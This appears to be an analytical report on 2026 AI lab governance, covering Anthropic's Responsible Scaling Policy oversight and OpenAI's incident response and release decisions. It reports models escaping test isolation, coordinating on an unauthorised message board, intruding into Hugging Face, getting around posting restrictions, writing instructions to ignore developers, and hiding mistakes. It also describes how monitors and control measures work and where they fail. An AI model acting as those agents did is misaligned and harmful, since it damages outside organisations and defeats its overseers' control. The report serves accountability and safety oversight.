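1. Internal specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
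3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy as a result.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT.
5. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

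The directors and trustees see the criticism as well as the conclusion, so they can find out what the company's own experts doubted, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to discover such things by chance.

The veto in the fifth step is the trust's strongest power over risk decisions under the policy. Anthropic put it in a sensible place, since a company under commercial pressure is most likely to argue that its competitors are just as dangerous. But the veto depends on whether marginal risk plays a major role, and the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the RSO, who also approves the report with the chief executive. They could avoid the veto by giving the marginal-risk argument less prominence.

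A bigger limitation is that the approval covers a Risk Report, and not every new model comes with one. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and in between, the RSO approves relevant decisions on development and release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must review such internal deployments and state whether they still seem reasonable. The board and the trust can learn from this review, but by then Anthropic may have used the model for months.

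### Outsiders, employees and auditors

Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a version leaves out too much. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on April 29, 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

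The conditions for reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. They must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm whose survival depends on further work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers publish their findings and can write what they like, as long as they protect confidential information.

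The review's weakness is its timing. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision. A critical review could still embarrass the company or change its next decision. Anthropic hopes to have this review take place before the board and the trust do theirs, and may later require it.

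Employees can also act as a check. At least 200 of them receive the final report unredacted, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full text. Anthropic said it narrowed the rule because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. A chief executive would still find it hard to keep 200 readers quiet, though Anthropic chooses who they are.

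Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO, one recipient must be a member of the board. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, and not to use contracts that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

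About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. For example, the firm could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer signed a report on time without assessing whether the officer should have refused.

| Version | In force from | Change in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | If-then commitments and safety levels |
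| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Capability and safeguards reports; internal criticism; a larger role for the RSO |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Company plans separate from industry recommendations; Risk Reports and Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
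| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | LTBT can request external reviews, approves reviewers and gets regular briefings |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised rules for analyses between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Full reports go to at least 200 staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. The company did not change the written policy that autumn, even though it went public and crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

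### The reports in practice

Anthropic wrote something like a Risk Report before version 3.0 required one. On February 10, 2026, it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Its rules did not strictly require the report, because Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold for automated research. But it admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked, so it wrote the report anyway.

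Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out its argument as a chain of claims about the company's models. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the models had strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive misalignment that testing had missed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Separate claims let readers see where the argument is weakest, which a single score of "medium risk" would not.

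The August report also describes a review before internal deployment, a stage that most companies' frameworks cover only in part. Another section contains Claude's review of the assessment. A model might notice errors that people miss, but it is an odd reviewer of the case for trusting models like itself. The RSP recognises the general problem and recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are good at deception.

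When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, its models did not yet require external review, and the company was running pilots. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see problems earlier than someone who reads a finished report.

### Two versions of one model

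Anthropic's most visible conditional releases are its Mythos models. On November 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both listed in its *Announcements*. The two use the same underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and get approval.

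Anthropic had been preparing for this arrangement since 2024. Under version 2.0 of its policy, the safeguards on a model open to everyone had to withstand intensive attacks, but access controls and monitoring could be enough for sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic planned to vet these users for trustworthiness and check that their work was beneficial. Under its current policy, trusted users can still be exempted from the filters.

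Approved access clearly helps a vaccine laboratory whose legitimate questions resemble those of a weapons maker. But safety then depends more on the vetting, and an approved organisation can still have a dishonest employee or poor security. This becomes more likely as Anthropic approves more organisations. None of the RSP's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so at least the cyber half of the restriction seems to rest on Anthropic's judgment.

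### A threshold crossed by forecast

On November 10, the day after the Mythos release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

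Anthropic would meet the threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, probably because AI was doing the research. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply the effective computing behind models by nine each year. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress rarely doubles when research effort does.

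Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July, when it decided that a steady rate of progress would not count even if that rate would have collapsed without AI. Zinner notes that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But external review depends on a particular model being highly capable, so Anthropic has crossed its most serious threshold without clearly triggering the review that the policy attaches to it. Until Anthropic concludes that a specific model has crossed the threshold, outside review may depend on whether the trust asks for it.

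### Did version 3 give up too much?

The main criticism of version 3 is that Anthropic replaced its promise to stop if it could not make a model safe enough with a promise to explain itself. It made the change when the safeguards at the next levels began to look unattainable, which is when a promise to stop would have mattered.

Anthropic answers that catastrophic risk depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one careful company stops, it argues, careless companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened.

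The case against stopping alone assumes that other companies would hardly react, as an invented example shows. Four careless companies and one careful company have equal numbers of customers. Each careless company creates 20 units of risk and the careful one creates 10, for a total of 90. If the careful company stops and its customers spread evenly over the others, each careless company grows by a quarter and creates 25 units, which raises the total to 100. But if the pause persuades just one of the four to adopt the careful company's safeguards, that company's risk halves to 12.5 and the total falls to 87.5, which is lower than before the pause.

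The example also assumes that when customers move to a competitor, the risk moves with them. That is roughly true of misuse, because a person refused by one chatbot can try another. It is less true of a model that speeds up research inside the company that built it, because no customers leave when the company stops using it. A competitor might soon build a similar model, but the delay could still be valuable. The collective-action argument is therefore weaker for automated research, the threshold Anthropic has reached, than for weapons.

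The old promise, however, was never as binding as it sounded. Anthropic's board could change it in consultation with the trust, and it did so. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so California cannot automatically enforce a promise in the RSP. A pledge to reach a level of security that experts consider unachievable would probably have ended in a long pause, a generous interpretation or a rewrite. Anthropic rewrote the pledge before it reached that point and explained why, which is better than reinterpreting the rule in the week of a launch.

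Anthropic has also become more open. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. It must also say so if it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms. But disclosure only restrains a company if someone acts on it, and the directors and trustees are best placed to do so. Their independence is therefore much more important under the rewritten policy than it was when the rule itself required Anthropic to stop.

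On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The pause shows that the company can hold back without a rule requiring it to, even though its new shareholders would presumably have preferred more launches.

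A pause on general release is narrower than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, which also covered training. It allows restricted releases and internal use, including automated research. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. No if-then commitment in the current policy specifies when the pause must end or what Anthropic must demonstrate first. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If it relies heavily on marginal risk, the trustees will have to decide for themselves whether to approve the report.

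## OpenAI's agent incident and the changes that followed, 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's safety framework dealt mostly with releases, but the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. On-call staff made the early decisions about it, and the directors who could halt a release may not have known that a decision was needed.

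### Eight weeks of warnings

The fullest account of who knew what is the technical report that OpenAI published after its investigation. The table follows that report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
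| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a test of hacking ability whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the test |
| July 5 | An internal service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline and made repairs over two days |
| July 7 | The repaired service was running | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
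| July 11 to 13 | No alert about the intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened on these days | Nothing |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert, then evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 21 | Preliminary findings | OpenAI disclosed its role |

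In May, agents in separate training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service, though OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Not For Private Gain puts this message board's eventual size at roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

At least two groups of employees noticed the board before July. But OpenAI wrote that in early July, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders had the authority to order a longer stop, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

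OpenAI had handled another model much better that spring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. A limited number of staff were using it under supervision and had told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website instead. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but outsiders had already used the results in their own work.

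After this and similar episodes, OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that could interrupt a session, then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it found evidence of its role at Hugging Face.

The difference seems to have arisen mostly because OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used the models for coding, and much less in research and testing.

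### Should the test have stopped in June?

The advice given on June 27 is more understandable than it seems in hindsight. A test of hacking ability is bound to set off security alerts, and if responders stopped every test that did, the tests would produce no results. As far as the responders knew, the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

But the responders had also found that the agents were coordinating, which the test did not require. Stopping the test would have done little harm, since OpenAI could run it again. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

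The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, reported one to the service's maker and let the tests continue. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or whether anyone objected.

The repair fixed the service but did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks when the message board and unauthorised internet access were available, so the model may have learned to look for both. Before the restart, both alignment researchers and the security team needed to ask why the agents had behaved this way.

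Critics and OpenAI disagree about how foreseeable the intrusion was. Not For Private Gain argues that the company's own disclosures strongly suggest it could have foreseen and avoided the intrusion, and quotes an employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI calls the case an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The critics are more convincing about the period after July 5. Before then, no one person seems to have had enough of the evidence to predict an attack on another company.

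### Hugging Face published first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. It did not yet know which model was behind the agents, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Not For Private Gain notes that Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI recognized the intrusion four days later, a week after it had ended. OpenAI's own security monitoring had raised the July 19 alert about activity inside the company's systems, so it would probably have stopped the tests even without Hugging Face. But it learned what its agents had done at Hugging Face by comparing evidence with that company. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI could then have taken much longer to find out.

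OpenAI told the public within a day of understanding what had happened. By July 23 it had reported stopping all work with that family of research models and locking away their weights, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

The first disclosure gave little detail. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. She wanted OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Hugging Face then released a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026).

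OpenAI later published a full technical report, in which it was unusually frank about its staff's early decisions. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings. OpenAI also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own conclusions. No earlier incident at OpenAI received this much outside scrutiny, though the company chose the reviewers.

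### Safeguards for customers but not for tests

To learn how dangerous a model is, a developer has to test it without the safeguards that would make it refuse, so OpenAI ran these tests without the filters and instructions it uses in its products. As a result, the least restrained version of a model exists inside the company before any release decision.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI's customers had this protection, but Hugging Face depended on the isolation of the test environment.

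OpenAI's April 2025 framework had the same gap. It treated capability tests as a source of evidence for later decisions, but covered the risk of running them in much less detail. A research prototype with no launch date was also not due for the ordinary pre-release review. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not close the gap, because it applied mainly to models used outside the company.

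METR had raised this concern eighteen months earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), warning that tests before deployment do not catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. It pointed out that laboratories take strict precautions with dangerous pathogens long before anyone deploys a product.

Tests run by outside companies had similar weaknesses. On July 29, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that a configuration error had let OpenAI models reach the internet from one of Irregular's tests. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system after an outside tester made a similar error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

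Anthropic's models had also gained access to other organisations' systems from a test that was not properly isolated. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a training pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic has not revised its Responsible Scaling Policy since July 8. There is no public sign that Meta or Anthropic changed who can stop a test because of these incidents.

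### What the Safety and Security Committee was told

In its July 21 disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new controls and their effects. A week later, the company added that it would take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

What the committee knew before July 20 is not public. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier containment failures, or whether it had any part in the decisions that followed them. It probably knew little about the message board, since the leaders of incident response did not know about it. By the time of the July 5 discovery, however, responders had evidence that models had taken control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a committee responsible for safety and security could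 reasonably expect to hear of that before the tests resumed.

The committee can halt a release, but this incident did not involve one. Its right to approve safety and security matters may well cover a decision to resume testing, but it can use that right only if someone recognises an operational decision as a safety decision and escalates it. On July 7, the people involved seem to have regarded the problem as a broken service that they had repaired.

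### The August training pause

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several separate measures:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI suspended frontier models' work in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.
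- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while staff ran smaller ones to collect evidence about the models' behaviour.

Much of the work on Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was also still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into them first.

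OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. The framework already committed OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it had adequate safeguards. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause may therefore have been partly a response to the incident and partly a step that the framework required or would soon have required.

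According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause was a real setback but a limited one, because two weeks is short compared with the months it takes to develop a major model. Not For Private Gain reported that the largest run restarted on August 28, ten days after the announcement.

OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the SAG nor the SSC, so outsiders can't tell whether either body asked for the pause or whether executives decided on it and told the SSC afterwards. The difference matters because executives can end a pause whenever they want if it was their own decision.

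### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

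In June the on-call staff decided that they did not have to stop. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing. Suppose the system sends 100 alarms, of which two are genuine, and staff can dismiss 70 of the false ones within half an hour. They would then pause 30 runs, 28 of them unnecessarily. Researchers will find this annoying, and staff will be under pressure to dismiss doubtful alarms more quickly.

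OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. If that work took up 30% of the company's total computing power, monitoring it would take about another 6%.

The models in the July tests had no such monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the main model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any rule that gives the strictest supervision to the most capable models has this weakness, because staff have to estimate a model's capability before they have finished testing it, and underestimating it is the most dangerous error.

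OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and OpenAI had one on June 27.

The less technical part of the plan may therefore matter more. OpenAI promised to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Paged staff could already end an experiment, and the company was building a way to end one automatically if nobody answered the page.

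### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks, at the end of July, during the investigation, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares to the public.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the first version of its article.

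In both accounts, separate leaders handle separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a full view of the risks. That would be a serious loss, because the agents' behaviour was partly a security problem and partly an alignment problem, and OpenAI found in its own report that such cases do not fit neatly into one category.

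Specialists who work close to the relevant research may spot problems sooner, and a common superior can supply the missing overview. Whether Jain's office does so depends on details OpenAI has not published, such as who combines the specialists' findings for the SAG. It is also unclear how many people still work only on assessment. There is no evidence that the change was connected to the incident, although the timing made the change look bad.

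### Six more incidents and a disclosure process

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe them in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another case, agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

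None of these incidents caused damage comparable to the intrusion at Hugging Face, but they show that the intrusion was not an isolated failure. The public did not learn of the oldest one for up to eleven months.

OpenAI introduced a disclosure process at the same time. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review.

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
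|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation is complete, though security or legal duties may delay the details. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can appeal to senior leadership.

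Such a process might have helped in May. The team that noticed the message board would have had an obvious place to report it, and the report would have reached people who study how models misbehave. Someone on that team would still have had to think the behaviour important enough to report.

OpenAI makes the final decision on whether to publish a case, and outsiders cannot count the cases it withholds. The deadlines are voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting because the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. The most serious cases are likely to be on the slowest track, since they tend to involve other organisations. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI moved much faster than this process would have required.

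Many security experts told Axios that basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Chen accepted part of the criticism, saying that capabilities had grown faster than OpenAI expected but that the company could also improve things internally.

### Written arguments before training continues

By late September OpenAI wanted to assess risk formally at an earlier stage. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Google asks for before some releases under its own framework. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

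Requiring a team to write down why it was safe to continue would address what went wrong on July 7, because the team would have had to explain the agents' behaviour as well as the repair. Later readers could also see which warning the team had missed or dismissed.

This argument is difficult to write, though, because staff cannot test the finished model as they can before a release. Before or during training, they have to predict how the model will behave after further training, using evidence from smaller runs and earlier versions. That evidence may mislead them if new abilities appear suddenly. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

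OpenAI restarted its largest run a month before publishing the guidelines. It may have written a similar argument internally for that run, but no such document is public.

More technical changes followed in the autumn. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company uses offline environments for training and testing, and has its strongest models attack them to find weaknesses before other models do. OpenAI's *Safety* news lists the November 9 announcement of Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads.

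OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought the measures together on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets out safeguards for each. During research, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When someone orders a research workload to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

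The automatic stop is the more important of the two changes. A faster switch would not have prevented the delay in June, because the delay came from people who saw no need to order a stop. The automatic stop removes that judgment in one clearly defined case, but people still have to judge strange behaviour that does not involve the internet and decide when to restart.

### The framework OpenAI has not finished

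OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices. No finished replacement appears to have been published by the end of November, although OpenAI had by then described many of the safeguards individually. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for safety standards the whole industry could share, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

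The delay matters because OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Not For Private Gain points out that this is why the April 2025 text did not specify safeguards for such a model. *Path to Astra* records that OpenAI nevertheless gave Astra that rating on September 1 under the existing framework. Not For Private Gain concludes that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them. Some improvisation was unavoidable, since rules from 2025 could hardly have anticipated what OpenAI's agents did in 2026, but the company had known that the framework lacked safeguards for a Critical model.

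OpenAI's published rules on who makes decisions date from April 2025. Until a new version appears, the chief executive or a delegate still decides on releases. The rules do not name anyone who must approve restarting a test after a model has escaped from it.

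## Release decisions at OpenAI in 2026

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of one model at the government's request, delayed a second, and cancelled a third weeks before its planned launch. These are the most clearly documented public cases of a developer holding back its own models, although the public record contains far more about test results than about who made the decisions.

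| Decision | Main evidence | Who decided, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays before mid-May | Unknown | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) asked, and the company did not resist |
| GPT-5.6, June: limited first release | Unknown | OpenAI, at the government's request; officials approved each customer |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September: delayed, then released | Tests of hacking ability, safeguards and alignment | OpenAI, which named nobody |
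| GPT-6.1 Astra, September: cancelled | Two alignment tests | OpenAI; the head of safety systems gave the reasons |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November: released | See below | Unknown |

### The committee's two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said it had also held up a model many other times by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

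Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that the committee uses its power. He was under oath and describing his own work. But he also had a reason to present the committee as effective, because OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the SSC reviews at least some models before launch, although OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains no such step. If a launch has to wait for that review, the SSC can delay it almost as effectively by requesting more data as by issuing a formal order. A request is also much easier to make, since no director has to declare the model unsafe.

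The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to matter much. In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not name the models or say why or for how long they were delayed, so a delay could be anything from a three-day wait for a test result to a two-month halt.

The delays can't have involved the later models in the table, which were all released after he testified. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new safety law by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied this. It is not publicly known whether the SSC had asked for changes to that model.

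### GPT-5.6 and the government's list of customers

On June 24, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, at the Trump administration's request. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) relays the details from The Information and Reuters. Altman wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, and he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

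OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it later compared with Astra, as High rather than Critical. OpenAI's framework therefore allowed a general release with adequate safeguards, but the government added a stage that the framework did not require.

The word "request" may understate the pressure on OpenAI. Earlier that month, the administration had used an emergency export control directive to force Anthropic to take its Mythos model and a companion model offline, even though Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners since April. Altman told staff that a staggered release was the fastest way to get to a broad one, which suggests he expected a broad release to take longer if OpenAI refused.

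The officials' power also differed from the SSC's in that they decided which organisations could use the model, while the SSC can withhold a model from everyone. The officials' criteria and the name of the office with the final say were not public, and outsiders could not tell whether the officials had turned anyone away. OpenAI and the White House had not commented when SiliconANGLE published its article.

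Six weeks later, the administration was still working on a regular process for taking part in release decisions, though it had already taken part in one. It had briefed some companies on a framework for evaluating models before release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

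### Four weeks from warning to release

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next major model, Astra. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
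- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Before it was sure of the risk, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. This time the company informed the administration voluntarily, a White House official told Axios. Axios suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risk.

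By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

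Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Memorised answers can produce a high test score, but they are a much less likely explanation for working attacks on unknown flaws, so the designation seems well founded.

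OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The safeguards had to address the danger of criminals using the model and of the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI had trained Astra to resist criminals' attempts to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of such attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each of ten methods independently had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also used classifiers, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and restricted access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

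To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitoring that could stop a customer's task. It also simulated the circumstances of the Hugging Face intrusion, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

On September 3 OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to organisations in its Daybreak Access program. Paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

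### The evidence against releasing Astra

The main reason for doubt also comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, which says that Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading this chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Astra often wrote less and left out the evidence that a monitor would need.

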